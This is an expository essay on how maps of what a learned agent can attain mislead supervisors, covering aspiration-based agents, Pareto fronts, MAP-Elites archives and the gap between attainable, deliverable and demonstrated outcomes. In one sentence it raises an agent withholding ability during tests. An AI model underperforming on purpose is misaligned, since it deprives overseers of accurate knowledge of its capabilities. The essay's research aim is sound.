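# Misleading estimates of what a learned agent can attain

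## What an outcome map is and how a supervisor uses one

Reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and a rule called the reward function scores each step with a number. Training shifts the agent toward behaviour that earns a high total, so the designers have to express everything they want in that one rule. Some researchers instead train agents first, measure what those agents bring about, and only then decide what to ask for. An *outcome map* is the resulting estimate of what an agent can bring about. The *supervisor* is the person or system that chooses from the map, and the *target* is the result the supervisor asks for.

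### The attainable set

The usual mathematical model of an agent is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of each next state given the present state and the action taken. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random with fixed probabilities. Most versions of the model also include a reward function. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a list of evaluation metrics, which are quantities that each step raises or lowers by some amount. A policy's *outcome vector* gives the total change in each metric over a whole episode, averaged over all the chance events. For a policy π that starts in state s, it is written V^π(s).

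Take a courier robot that leaves its depot every morning. Two meters record its day: parcels delivered and energy used, in kilowatt-hours (kWh). It has four policies, with these daily averages:

| Policy | Parcels per day | kWh used | Tramples a flower bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | no |
| Road | 6 | 6 | no |
| Garden shortcut | 10 | 5 | yes |
| Night route | 8 | 5.5 | no |

The courier's map holds only the two middle columns. Nobody fitted a meter for flowers.

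The *attainable set* collects the outcome vectors of all policies in some stated class, Π, from a stated starting point:

V(s) = { V^π(s) : π ∈ Π }

For the courier, it is much larger than four points because a policy may choose at random. If the robot tosses a fair coin each morning, taking the shortcut on heads and idling on tails, it averages (5, 2.5), halfway between the two outcomes. Biasing the coin moves the average along the line between them, and a random choice among idle, road and shortcut can produce any average in the triangle they form. The set of all such averages is the convex hull. Here its corners are (0, 0), (6, 6) and (10, 5), and its area is ½ · |6·5 − 6·10| = 15. The night route adds no corner because (8, 5.5) is the midpoint between road and shortcut. Suppose that no policy available to the courier has an average outside this triangle.

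A simple shape like this is typical. Dima and colleagues prove that in a finite process where no state ever recurs, V(s) is the convex hull of the outcome vectors of *pure* policies, the ones that use neither memory nor chance. They first show that for any policy with memory, there is a memoryless one that takes each action in each state as often on average, and so has the same expected totals. A corner of a convex set is the point furthest out in some direction, so it solves an ordinary problem of maximising one weighted sum, and such problems always have a solution without randomness. A supervisor who knew the corners would therefore know every expected outcome the agent could attain. But the number of pure policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so outside toy problems nobody can list them all, and the supervisor has to rely on an estimate.

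### Why choose from a map at all

The standard alternative is to write a reward and see what happens. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe the routine: an engineer assigns points and penalties to events, trains the agent, watches it, and rewrites the numbers until the behaviour is acceptable. They call this a semi-blind process, and the courier shows why. Let the reward be w for each parcel minus (1 − w) for each kWh, with w between 0 and 1. Idling then scores 0 and the shortcut scores 15w − 5. Below w = 1/3 the best policy is to do nothing, and above it the best policy is ten parcels a day through the garden. The road scores 12w − 6 and the night route 13.5w − 5.5, and both lose to the shortcut at every w. An engineer who would like about seven parcels a day can turn that dial for weeks without seeing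 them. (Hayes and colleagues make the general point with a power plant: doubling the reward for output need not double the output.)

Hayes and colleagues also raise less mathematical objections to using a single reward. Whoever writes the reward makes a trade-off that may be someone else's to make, such as the government responsible for a reservoir that has to serve farmers, shore dwellers and a hydroelectric plant. A single score also explains little afterwards. If a robot smashes a vase, the only explanation available from a scalar agent is that swerving would have lowered its value by 3.451. With separate metrics, the explanation might be that swerving would have raised the chance of running into the dog by half a percentage point, and the owner could then dispute either the estimate or the priority. When preferences change, a supervisor with a map can pick another target, whereas a single-reward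 agent would need retraining. As evidence that settling for an acceptable policy can mean missing a better one, Hayes and colleagues cite two studies of the same wet-clutch controller. The earlier study used one reward and got acceptable results. The later one compared policies under several ways of weighing speed against torque loss, and some of them beat the originals.

Some researchers disagree, holding that a single number can always express what people want, and Hayes and colleagues grant that a known utility function turns many objectives into one. The courier's supervisor could write a reward that peaks at seven parcels and 3 kWh, but the formula wouldn't show that no policy can achieve this. On the triangle's lower edge each parcel takes half a kWh, so seven parcels need at least 3.5 kWh. A supervisor uses a map mainly to learn whether an outcome is attainable before ordering it.

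A different motive comes from AI safety. SatisfIA, a research project at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research led by Jobst Heitzig, develops agents that do not maximise anything, on the grounds that maximising is unsafe whenever the objective differs from what people want. In *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction*, Jacobs, Heitzig and colleagues (2024) suspect that people could not write down any objective function that would be safe to maximise, because people disagree about values, values are hard to formalise, and nobody might be able to verify whether a capable agent follows a very complicated specification. The suspicion is reasonable, but they offer it as a working premise rather than a finding, and they describe the project as exploratory, without clear conclusions so far.

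The resulting design is the clearest case of choosing from a map. In the version by Dima and colleagues, the supervisor gives the agent an *aspiration set*, a convex region of outcome vectors, any of which would be acceptable. Their example is a shopping trip for ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples in any mixture, at no more than one euro apiece. The agent doesn't have to buy as many as possible or find the lowest price. A policy fulfils the aspiration if its outcome vector lies in the region, and the aspiration is feasible if the region overlaps the attainable set. For the courier, an aspiration of seven to eight parcels is feasible with a limit of 5 kWh but not with a limit of 3 kWh.

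Given a feasible aspiration, the agent works forward one step at a time:

1. For each action it considers, it finds the outcomes that would remain attainable after taking that action.
2. Inside each of those sets it picks a smaller aspiration, and it picks probabilities for the actions so that the blend of the smaller aspirations falls within the current one.
3. It draws an action and carries it out.
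4. In the new state it sets a fresh aspiration, within what is attainable from there, so that the average over all the states that might have come up still honours the promise made in step 2.

Each step leaves the agent with an aspiration it can still meet, so by the end of the episode the expected totals fall within the region the supervisor asked for. To keep the geometry manageable, the algorithm replaces the true attainable sets with simplices (triangles, when there are two metrics) spanned by a few reference policies. The simplices always lie inside the true sets.

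The agent can usually meet a request in more than one way. Taking the night route on nine days out of ten and idling on the other averages (7.2, 4.95), while taking the shortcut on three days out of four and idling on the other averages (7.5, 3.75). Both satisfy "seven to eight parcels for at most 5 kWh". Dima and colleagues want to use this freedom for safety, for instance by preferring actions with few side effects or by choosing at random among adequate actions, since a random action is unlikely to be unusual in a harmful way. The freedom disappears if the supervisor always asks for the most extreme point on offer. The supervisor is then doing the maximising that the agent was designed to avoid, and the agent's design can't prevent it.

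The guarantee also rests on a more basic assumption, that the agent has the correct attainable sets. Dima and colleagues compute theirs from a model whose probabilities they know. They note that reinforcement learning could approximate the reference policies where no such model exists, and they report encouraging preliminary experiments with a single metric. But an agent that relies on learning checks feasibility against an outcome map. A target that overlaps the map but misses the true set will pass that check, even though no policy can fulfil it.

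### Three ways to learn a map

Multi-objective reinforcement learning tries to maximise every metric (flipping the sign of any that should be low) and looks for all the best compromises. One policy *dominates* another if it does at least as well on every metric and better on at least one, and the undominated policies form the *Pareto front*. A common way to find them is to choose a set of weights, train a policy with an ordinary learner to maximise the weighted sum, record its outcome vector, and repeat with new weights where the record has gaps. Hayes and colleagues explain that if the agent may randomise, a finite set containing one best policy for every weighting is enough, because random mixtures of those policies supply the rest of the front. A reservoir operator might not allow randomising, because a policy with a small chance of draining the lake is unacceptable however good its average.

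After training, the supervisor reviews the front and picks a point. This works well if people always want more of each metric, or always want less of it. In the courier example, the shortcut delivers more parcels than the road or the night route and uses less energy than either. It therefore dominates both, and a Pareto map drops them by design, leaving only the line from idling to the shortcut. But the road and the night route are the two working routes that spare the flower bed. An aspiration-based agent has no reason to discard them, since it does not assume that more of a metric is always better.

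A conditioned policy takes the user's preference among objectives as an extra input, so that one policy can cover many compromises. Training a separate policy for each compromise takes a lot of computation. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-objective learning, contrasts methods that train a single conditioned policy with methods that generate a population of solutions. In *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), the policy steers a humanoid robot, and the input is a list of weights, one per objective, which the user can adjust without changing the network. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) applies the idea to trucks. To draw a map from such a policy, the supervisor runs it at many preference settings and plots the outcomes.

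The input can also be the outcome itself. Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022), in *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, train a network that takes the current state, a desired total for each objective and the number of steps left, and returns an action. The training data come from the agent's own past episodes. After an episode, the totals earned from each step onward are known, so each action becomes an example of what to do in that state to earn those totals in that many steps. If the courier delivered eight parcels for 5.5 kWh one day, that day's actions become examples of how to meet the request (8, 5.5). The agent acts randomly in early episodes and aims for better totals in later ones. The method prunes its stored examples so that they stay spread over different compromises. *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* (2022) applies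 the same network to epidemic policy and, after each step, subtracts what that step earned from the outstanding request.

Such a network accepts any list of numbers as a request, including (10, 4), which the courier cannot deliver, so it matters a great deal whether the map plots requests or results. Even a map of results can mislead, as de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*. The usual scores depend only on the set of points that an agent produced. One of them, expected utility, uses the best point in that set for each weighting, even if the agent produced that point under a different weighting. A courier that ignored its input and chose at random each morning whether to idle or take the shortcut all day would therefore score perfectly, because both points would appear on the map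 after enough trial days. But a supervisor who set the dial to "deliver" would get an idle robot half the time. The researchers propose measuring *controllability* instead, using the rank correlation between the weight on an objective and the return that the agent then earns on it. This correlation would be about zero for the random courier. A useful map therefore stores each result with the request that produced it.

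*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes quality-diversity methods as a search for a collection of good solutions that differ from one another. The best-known method is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) set out in full in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The user chooses a measure of performance and a few features that describe behaviour, then divides the feature space into a grid of cells, which serves as the archive. The algorithm first places some random solutions in the grid. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell, alters a copy of the solution stored there, tests the copy, and assigns it to the cell that matches its features. The copy is stored if that cell is empty or if it performs better than the solution already there, so a solution can hold a cell because of one lucky test.

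An archive keeps behaviour that a Pareto front discards. If the user sorts the courier's policies by time of day and by the share of the trip spent off the road, the archive has separate cells for the road, the night route and the shortcut, and each cell records the most parcels found for that kind of trip. However, the features the user chooses determine which policies the archive keeps. If the user sorts by parcels and kWh instead, the night route shares a cell with a half-and-half mixture of the road and the shortcut, because both average 8 parcels and 5.5 kWh, and the archive keeps only one of them.

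In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) built an archive of this kind for a six-legged robot and used it as a map. The features were the share of time that each leg spent on the ground, at five levels per leg, which makes 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. The search in simulation filled about 13,000 of them with gaits, each the fastest found for its cell. After damage, the robot tried the most promising gait in the archive, measured its real speed, and revised the predictions for similar gaits. It repeated this until a gait reached 90% of the best speed still predicted. With a leg missing, it walked at a median of 0.21 metres per second, compared with 0.04 for a standard hand-designed gait. The supervisor here is a program, and Cully and colleagues set it to give the simulated entries low confidence from the start, because no one had tried them on the physical robot.

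### False inclusion and false exclusion

A *false inclusion* is an outcome that the map shows as attainable although no policy in the class produces it. A *false exclusion* is an attainable outcome that the map omits. A single wrong number can cause both. Suppose that a faulty meter records the courier's shortcut as using 4 kWh instead of 5. The map now contains (10, 4), which no policy produces, and omits (10, 5), which the shortcut does produce. The error also affects the blends. Delivering seven parcels for 3 kWh is impossible, but it falls well inside the new outline, so a supervisor could choose it even though it is far from the mismeasured corner.

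If the robot's training never takes it through the garden, the map underestimates what the robot can attain. Its corners are (0, 0), (6, 6) and (8, 5.5), and its area is 7.5, half the true area. The supervisor concludes that the robot can handle at most eight parcels, and might buy a second robot as a result.

False inclusions are also easier to discover than false exclusions. A false inclusion tends to surface when someone requests the impossible outcome and measures the result, but a false exclusion can persist indefinitely because nobody requests an outcome that isn't on the map. Proving that an outcome is attainable takes only one *witness policy*, a policy that someone has run and shown to produce it, while proving that an outcome is unattainable takes an argument about every policy in the class. Mouret and Clune acknowledge this difficulty for their own archives. A cell can be empty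 because physics forbids any robot of that height and weight, or because the search failed to find one that exists, and an empty cell looks the same in both cases. About 2,600 of the six-legged robot's cells were empty and could have been so for either reason.

The damage to the flower bed is a *side effect*, a consequence of the agent's behaviour that the outcome vector does not record, so it falls under neither heading. The point (10, 5) belongs on the courier's map, and the shortcut is its witness. More training won't reveal the damage. Hayes and colleagues describe a comparable case, in which a traffic controller has a single metric for pollution across a district. The designers learn that pollution is high around a school only after someone inspects where it falls. They then split the metric in two and learn the map again.

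## Attainable by which agent, and in what sense

Whether a point on a map is a false inclusion depends on which class of policies the map is meant to cover and on what it means to produce an outcome. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to planning when the environment's probabilities are uncertain, defines the achievable set separately for each class of policies, such as those that ignore the past, or those that also never randomise. A supervisor with one trained robot in the depot usually cares about an even smaller set, the things this robot will do when asked.

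### Three nested sets

Suppose the courier company has trained a conditioned policy, and let v(g) be the outcome vector that the robot produces when the supervisor makes request g. A map could then be an estimate of any of these:

- the *attainable set*, { V^π(s) : π in Π }, which covers every policy in the class;
- the *deliverable set*, { v(g) : g any request }, which covers only what this robot does in response to some request;
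- the *demonstrated set*, { v(g) : g a tested request }, which covers the requests that someone has tried and measured.

Each set contains the one below it, as long as Π includes everything the robot does. (If Π excludes randomising and the robot tosses coins, it can deliver averages outside the "attainable" set.)

Suppose the robot never entered the garden in training, so it takes the night route when asked for ten parcels. Testers have so far tried only the requests "stay at home" and "six parcels".

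| Outcome | Attainable | Deliverable | Demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 6), road | yes | yes | yes |
| (8, 5.5), night route | yes | yes | no |
| (10, 5), shortcut | yes | no | no |
| (10, 4), faulty meter | no | no | no |

A map that shows (10, 5) correctly describes what the environment allows but overstates what the robot can do now, so a supervisor who relies on it to order ten parcels will get eight. A map that shows only idling and the road is an accurate test record, but it omits something else the robot would do if asked. Which error matters depends on the decision. To place an order today, the supervisor needs the deliverable set. To decide whether to pay for more training, the supervisor needs to know how much larger the attainable set is.

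The gap between those two sets can differ between agents, even when the same method trained them. Reymond and colleagues tested their network on Deep Sea Treasure, a small benchmark in which a submarine trades fuel against the value of the treasure it brings back. The problem has exactly ten best compromises, which the researchers could calculate. They scored each trained network by how far it fell short on the compromise it served worst, so a score of zero means it missed nothing. Over five training runs, the mean score was 0.039 and the standard deviation was 0.087. The scores can't be negative, and five non-negative numbers with that mean can hardly be more spread out. So four of the networks must have missed almost nothing, while the fifth missed some compromise by about 0.2. All ten compromises were attainable throughout, but whether they were all deliverable depended on which of the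 five networks the supervisor had. As Reymond and colleagues point out, the score also requires the true set of best compromises, so it is only available for test problems with known answers.

A map also applies to a particular starting state, and entries for different starting states can't always be combined. Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process*, prove that picking an attainable vector separately for each starting state can give a combination that no single policy produces, if policies may use only the present state and the time. For example, suppose a robot from the north depot and a robot from the south depot reach the garden gate at the same time. The north robot can attain the shortcut's result and the south robot can attain the road's, so each entry is correct by itself. But a shared policy based only on location and time has to treat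 both robots alike at the gate, so it can't produce both results. A policy that could also use the robot's starting depot would be able to.

### Averages, probabilities and single days

The courier's figures so far have been daily averages. Suppose now that the road brings exactly 6 parcels every day, the night route exactly 8 and the shortcut exactly 10. A robot that tosses a fair coin each morning between the road and the shortcut still shares the point (8, 5.5) with the night route, but it brings either 6 or 10 parcels on any given day, never 8.

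"The robot can deliver eight parcels" could therefore mean several things. It could mean that the robot delivers eight parcels *in expectation*, which it does under both policies. It could mean that the robot delivers at least eight *with a stated probability*, say on at least 90% of days. The night route meets that standard, but the coin toss, at 50%, does not. Or it could mean that the robot achieves exactly (8, 5.5) *on a single run*, that is, in one day, which never happens under the coin toss.

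Expectation is a good standard if the supervisor cares about long-run totals. The coin-tossing courier's daily count has a standard deviation of 2, so its average over 100 days has a standard deviation of 0.2 and will nearly always fall between 7.5 and 8.5. A customer who pays by the quarter wouldn't notice the daily variation, but a clinic that needs eight blood samples every morning would be short half the time.

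How often the robot tosses the coin also matters. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (Main and Randour, 2025) defines mixing strategies as drawing one non-random strategy at the start and following it for the whole play. If a play is one day, this describes the courier above. If a play is the robot's entire working life, the robot tosses once and then delivers either six parcels every day or ten parcels every day. The expected daily outcome is still (8, 5.5), but this robot's average will never come close to it.

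Multi-objective reinforcement learning has a standard way to express this difference. Let G be the vector of totals from one run, and let u be a utility function that maps it to a single number. Scalarised expected returns (SER) is u(E[G]), the utility of the expected returns, and expected scalarised returns (ESR) is E[u(G)], the expected utility of the returns. Hayes and colleagues illustrate the two with a commuter. SER is the right criterion if the employer is flexible, because early days make up for late ones, and ESR is right if the employer fines every late arrival. For the clinic, let u be 1 when at least eight samples arrive and 0 otherwise. The night route then scores 1 under both criteria, while the coin toss scores 1 under SER and ½ under ESR.

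When u is a weighted sum, SER and ESR always agree, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Otherwise they can disagree completely. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which one policy has one and a half times another's expected return on both objectives but zero utility in every episode. An outcome map that plots expected totals gives a supervisor enough information for SER, but may not for ESR. Designers also can't simply switch an ordinary learner to ESR, because such learners rely on splitting a total into what the agent has earned and what it has still to earn, and Hayes and colleagues note that a non-linear utility doesn't split that way. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective, lists the two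 criteria separately, and labels the version that applies a function after averaging "outer".

Some harms happen within part of a run. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, consider three workers who share three tasks that involve toxic substances. A worker's daily dose is the task's toxicity times one minus the worker's skill, plus some random variation. The most skilled worker takes 17.5 units a day on the worst task, which is below 25, the midpoint of the curve for harm from one day's dose. Over a 30-day month, that adds up to 525 units, well above 400, the midpoint of the curve for longer exposure. But if another worker takes over the task for a day, that worker gets 28 or 56 units, which is over the daily midpoint. Mertens and colleagues argue that existing methods handle only one timescale at a time. Even an accurate map of monthly totals could fail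 to show a supervisor which schedules give someone a harmful dose in a single day.

Someone whose map holds only expected totals can partly remedy this by adding the probability of an event. Dima and colleagues point out that a metric can be an indicator, worth 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected value is the event's probability. If the courier has a third meter that reads 1 on days with at least eight parcels, the coin toss sits at (8, 5.5, 0.5) and the night route at (8, 5.5, 1), and the supervisor can ask for a third coordinate of at least 0.9. But somebody has to think of the event before drawing the map, and the robot has to count its parcels during the day. Without such a metric, the guarantee that Dima and colleagues prove covers only expected totals. They treat low variance as an extra consideration for choosing among actions.

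### What the space between two points presupposes

The courier's attainable set is a filled triangle only because the robot may randomise. Feinstein and colleagues use an example with a single choice, left or right, after which costs accumulate on one objective or the other. If the agent counts each later step's cost at 90% of the previous one's, going left costs (9, 0) and going right costs (0, 9). A deterministic policy can reach only those two results, while choosing by a fair coin gives (4.5, 4.5). People used to single-reward agents may overlook this. With one objective, randomising never helps, because an average of two numbers can't beat the better of them.

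Some points can't be reached without the coin. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) proves, under a technical assumption, that only a combination of the two policies at an edge's ends can reach a point between them. On the courier's edge from idling to the shortcut, every point uses half a kWh per parcel. The road and the night route both use more, so any share of either would move the average off the edge. A supervisor who picks (5, 2.5) has therefore picked a lottery between no parcels and ten, even if the map doesn't show this.

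Where randomising is acceptable, it makes maps easy to fill in. Main and Randour show that with d metrics whose expected totals are always finite, a mixture of at most d + 1 non-random strategies reproduces any expected outcome exactly. Mixing can also achieve combinations that no single non-random strategy can. In their example, a commuter can cycle or wait for a train during a strike, and wants to arrive within 40 time units with a probability above 90% and in under 27 on average. No non-random strategy meets both targets, but a lottery between "always wait for the train" and "try the train twice, then cycle" does.

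Hayes and colleagues observe that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine. If the courier's customers feel the same way, its attainable set shrinks from a filled triangle to four isolated points, and everything else inside the outline is a false inclusion. A rota that alternates road and shortcut would still average eight parcels over every two days, but whether that is good enough again depends on whether averages or single days matter. Randomisation also matters in Deep Sea Treasure, where the ten compromises form a front that bends inward, so a straight line between the two extreme dives passes beyond the other eight. A map that includes the line therefore shows better averages than any of those eight dives can give. If the submarine may randomise, it can attain those averages, although a supervisor who gets only one dive might still prefer one of the eight. If it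 may not, every point on the line except the two ends is a false inclusion.

Trained agents often don't randomise, even where nobody objects to it. The network built by Reymond and colleagues samples its actions during training, but afterwards it always takes the action it rates highest. To get a mixture from it, the supervisor would have to toss the coin to choose which of two requests to submit. If the supervisor requested the midpoint instead, the network might take the night route, if it has learned one, or do something else.

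*Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) identifies one exception. It proves that when no single state ever has a positive probability, the outcomes of deterministic policies alone already form a convex set. In such processes, a deterministic policy can use randomness in its surroundings instead of tossing a coin. For example, a courier that reads its clock to the microsecond can follow a fixed rule of taking the shortcut when the last digit is even, and its average results will match those of a coin toss.

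The other exception concerns maps with one column per environment, such as parcels in dry weather and parcels in snow. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives a small example in which a policy is a single number x, the probability of taking one of two actions at each choice, and each policy is scored in two models. Solving its equations gives the scores 2x/(1 + x) and 8(1 − x)/(2 − x). The extremes, at x = 0 and x = 1, are (0, 4) and (1, 0), and the point halfway between them is (0.5, 2). But a policy that scores 0.5 in the first model scores 3.2 in the second, so no policy of this form reaches the halfway point. Tossing a coin once at the start to pick one of the two actions, and taking that action at every choice, would reach it.

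### One success against many failures

A single witness policy proves that an outcome is attainable, up to sampling error, but how much testing it needs depends on what "attainable" means. One day with eight parcels proves that such a day can happen. Supporting "at least eight parcels on 90% of days" takes 29 successful days in a row, if the days are independent, because a policy with a lower success rate would succeed on all 29 less than 5% of the time. For an average, the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of days. In each case, the policy has to be run before it counts as proof. Reymond and colleagues compare their network with MONES, a method that can generate endless new policies for different compromises, and say its main drawback is that a policy's return is unknown until the policy is executed.

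Papers also differ on what the witness has to do. Main and Randour call a vector achievable if some strategy does at least as well on every component. By that standard the courier can achieve seven parcels for 6 kWh, since the shortcut delivers more parcels with less energy. But no policy averages exactly (7, 6), which lies just outside the triangle. This is harmless for a supervisor who always wants more parcels and less energy, but an aspiration-based agent with a narrow target around (7, 6) would have no policy that meets it.

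Failures are much weaker evidence about what is attainable than successes. If a policy has failed on 300 independent days out of 300, its success rate is probably below 1%, but an outcome is unattainable only if no policy can reach it. Suppose the garden gate has a keypad with a four-digit code, and the robot has tried 5,000 codes without success. If one of the remaining 5,000 opens the gate, the shortcut is as attainable as it was before the first attempt. The failures should still lower a supervisor's estimate. A supervisor who began with even odds that some four-digit code works, and thought all codes equally likely, should now put the chance at one in three. After 10,000 failures the chance would be zero, but only because the supervisor assumed that codes have four digits and that the keypad works. If a code could have any number of digits, no finite number of failures would rule out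 the shortcut. Other assumptions, such as a known limit on the battery's charge, can rule out an outcome before any attempt. Failures are also weaker evidence when the agent might be withholding ability in the tests.

### Whether only the demonstrated set matters

A practical engineer might say that all this is academic and that the supervisor should order only what tests have shown, since a real reservoir isn't run on hypothetical policies. There are good reasons for this view. Demonstrated outcomes can't be artefacts of a formula, and Reymond and colleagues claim only that they expect their network to be reliable for returns like those in its training data, or marginally better ones. Refusing to go beyond the test record is sensible where a failed order would have serious consequences.

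Relying on the demonstrated set still involves some speculation, though, because the set only records past runs. Anyone who uses it to decide what to request is predicting that the same request will have the same result, which is a belief about the deliverable set. If the coin-tossing courier brought ten parcels yesterday, ten has been demonstrated on a single run, but the clinic can't count on ten tomorrow.

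A strict version of the rule would also stop agents from improving. To explore, the algorithm of Reymond and colleagues picks one of the best returns on record, raises one objective by a random amount of up to one standard deviation, and requests that higher return from the network. They explain that requesting the recorded return itself would only make the network repeat the old episode. The six-legged robot of Cully and colleagues was in a similar position after losing a leg, since no one had tested any of the gaits in its archive on the damaged body.

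The rule fails most clearly when the supervisor wants to prevent something. If the owner of the flower bed asks whether the robot could get into the garden, it isn't enough to know that the robot never went there during testing. The owner needs to know what the robot would do under requests nobody has tried yet and, if the company might retrain it, what any policy could make it do.

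## Outcomes missing because training never explored them

A map built from trained agents omits anything those agents never tried. In the courier example, the map omits the garden shortcut, which a robot can fail to find even when its meters and learning rule work correctly.

### How an early success ends the search

Suppose the robot starts by acting at random. It passes the garden gate every morning, and taking the shortcut from there requires five particular moves in a row, with four possible moves at each step. A random robot gets all five right with probability (1/4)⁵, or on average once every 1,024 mornings. If it discovers the road and the night route within its first 100 days, the chance that it has also found the shortcut by then is about 9%.

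The robot now has something that works. A common training rule is to take the best-known action on most moves and a random one on the rest, say 10%. None of the five garden moves is the robot's preferred one, so each has a probability of 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.025, and all five together have a probability of about one in 100 million. The robot still explores, but at one attempt each morning, it would need about 280,000 years to find the shortcut.

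Meanwhile, nearly every trip it adds to its training data follows the road or the night route. Learning from old trips doesn't help much. *GCHR* (2025), which studies agents that learn to reach goals, points out that replaying the actions that once achieved a goal gives the agent nothing to try in a state from which it has never reached that goal. The paper's remedy is to borrow actions that led to other goals and use those goals as intermediate steps. This widens the choice of actions, but the method has no explicit mechanism for exploring.

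When the supervisor asks for ten parcels, the robot takes the night route and the tester records eight. The robot never tried the garden, but this looks like a test of its limit. The resulting map has an area of 7.5 instead of 15, and the missing half affects modest requests too. The map shows that seven parcels need at least 4.8 kWh, when the true minimum is 3.5, so a supervisor who wants seven parcels delivered using 4 kWh will wrongly conclude that this is impossible. Nothing on the map marks the gap, and the same map would be correct for a courier whose garden was walled off.

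### A trap in the far corner

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which the same thing happened to a trained agent. The experiment used a square area with a goal region towards the lower left and a trap towards the upper right. A simulated user labelled positions as good, unsafe or neutral, and a network learned to predict the labels. During training the agent started in the lower left corner, near the goal, but in the test it started in the upper right corner and had to get around the trap.

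Two baseline methods asked the user only about places that the agent had visited. One steered the agent by the network's current predictions and the other moved it at random. Neither ever succeeded in the test. Their networks recognised no unsafe states, and their agents often got caught in the trap. DeepMind's own account of the work, *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019), says that such methods "immediately find the goal, then fail to continue exploring".

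That explanation fits the first baseline better than the second. The random agent had no goal to settle for, and it missed the trap because random moves from one corner rarely lead to the opposite one. So removing the incentive to stop early isn't enough to fill the gap in the data. The networks also made predictions for places without data, and they predicted that continuing up and to the right, past the goal, was good. Missing the trap is worse than missing two extra parcels because the trap is harmful.

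ReQueST, the method Reddy and colleagues propose, doesn't require the agent to visit states for the user to label them. It uses a model of the environment to generate hypothetical trajectories and asks the user to label those. It looks for trajectories that the network scores highest or lowest, trajectories for which the network's predictions are least certain, and trajectories that differ most from those already labelled. In the navigation task, the network learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the agent never crashed.

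This demonstrates the mechanism but not how often it occurs. Reddy and colleagues deliberately moved the starting point, used simulated users and ran three random seeds. ReQueST also needs a model of the environment, which they trained on data from random policies. DeepMind concedes that such models are hard to get for visual settings with complex dynamics. The courier company would still need a source of information about what lies behind the gate.

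### Compromises that no weighting selects

If training only maximises weighted sums, it can miss attainable outcomes even when the agent has visited every state. Suppose the company adds a slow mode that delivers 4 parcels a day for 2.5 kWh, and that its customers won't accept a random choice between policies. No other fixed policy does at least as well on both metrics, so the slow mode belongs on the Pareto front. With a reward of w per parcel minus (1 − w) per kWh, it scores 6.5w − 2.5. Idling beats it whenever w is below 0.38, and the shortcut beats it whenever w is above 0.29. These ranges overlap, so the slow mode loses at every w, and an engineer who tries every weighting will never find it.

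On a plot, maximising a weighted sum means sliding a straight line across the policies until it reaches the last one. The line can only end at points where the front bulges outwards, so it can't end at the slow mode, which lies in a *concave* region between idling and the shortcut.

If the customers did accept coin tosses, the company would lose nothing, since taking the shortcut on two days in five averages 4 parcels for 2 kWh. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that maximising weighted sums with all weights positive yields exactly the Pareto-optimal policies when policies may randomise, but can miss some when they may not. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reasonably defends linear weighting on the basis of the guarantee for randomised policies, and adds that linear weighting works with ordinary single-reward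 learners. But the guarantee doesn't hold for the many trained agents that act without randomising. *gTLO* (2022) describes the set of policies that linear weighting finds as incomplete for this reason, and *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the missing concave regions among its own limitations.

Qiu and colleagues recommend a different formula, Tchebycheff scalarisation. For each objective i, take the best value V\*ᵢ that any policy attains on that objective alone, and measure how far short the policy falls. Then weight the shortfalls and minimise the largest:

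max over i of λᵢ (V\*ᵢ + ι − Vᵢ)

Here the λᵢ are the weights and ι is a constant small enough to ignore in the courier example. With a weight of 0.3 on parcels and 0.7 on energy, idling scores 3, the shortcut 3.5 and the slow mode 1.8, so the slow mode wins with the lowest score. Qiu and colleagues prove that this formula can select any Pareto-optimal outcome given suitable weights, whether or not policies may randomise. Their learning algorithms work only for policies that may randomise, and they leave the deterministic case open. The formula also needs the best attainable value on each objective, which a learner has to estimate. A courier that never entered the garden would estimate the maximum number of parcels as 8 instead of 10.

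### When training replaces the request

A conditioned policy can also lose outcomes that the same learner would otherwise have kept. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) traces one such loss to hindsight relabeling, a popular way to train with less data.

The technique was first used with goals. If a robot sets out for the kitchen and ends up in the hall, the learner stores the trip again as if the hall had been the goal. This is sound because the hall is a legitimate goal and those moves do lead there. With several objectives, the learner instead replaces the requested weighting with the trade-off the agent achieved. But an agent doesn't reach a weighting the way a robot reaches a hall. A simulated one-legged hopper, for example, might be asked to balance speed against energy and fall over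 after a few dozen steps. We can learn little from those steps about how to balance the two, yet training treats their trade-off as the one the supervisor wanted. After many such episodes, the critic (the part of the agent that estimates how good an action is) has been trained on only a narrow range of requests.

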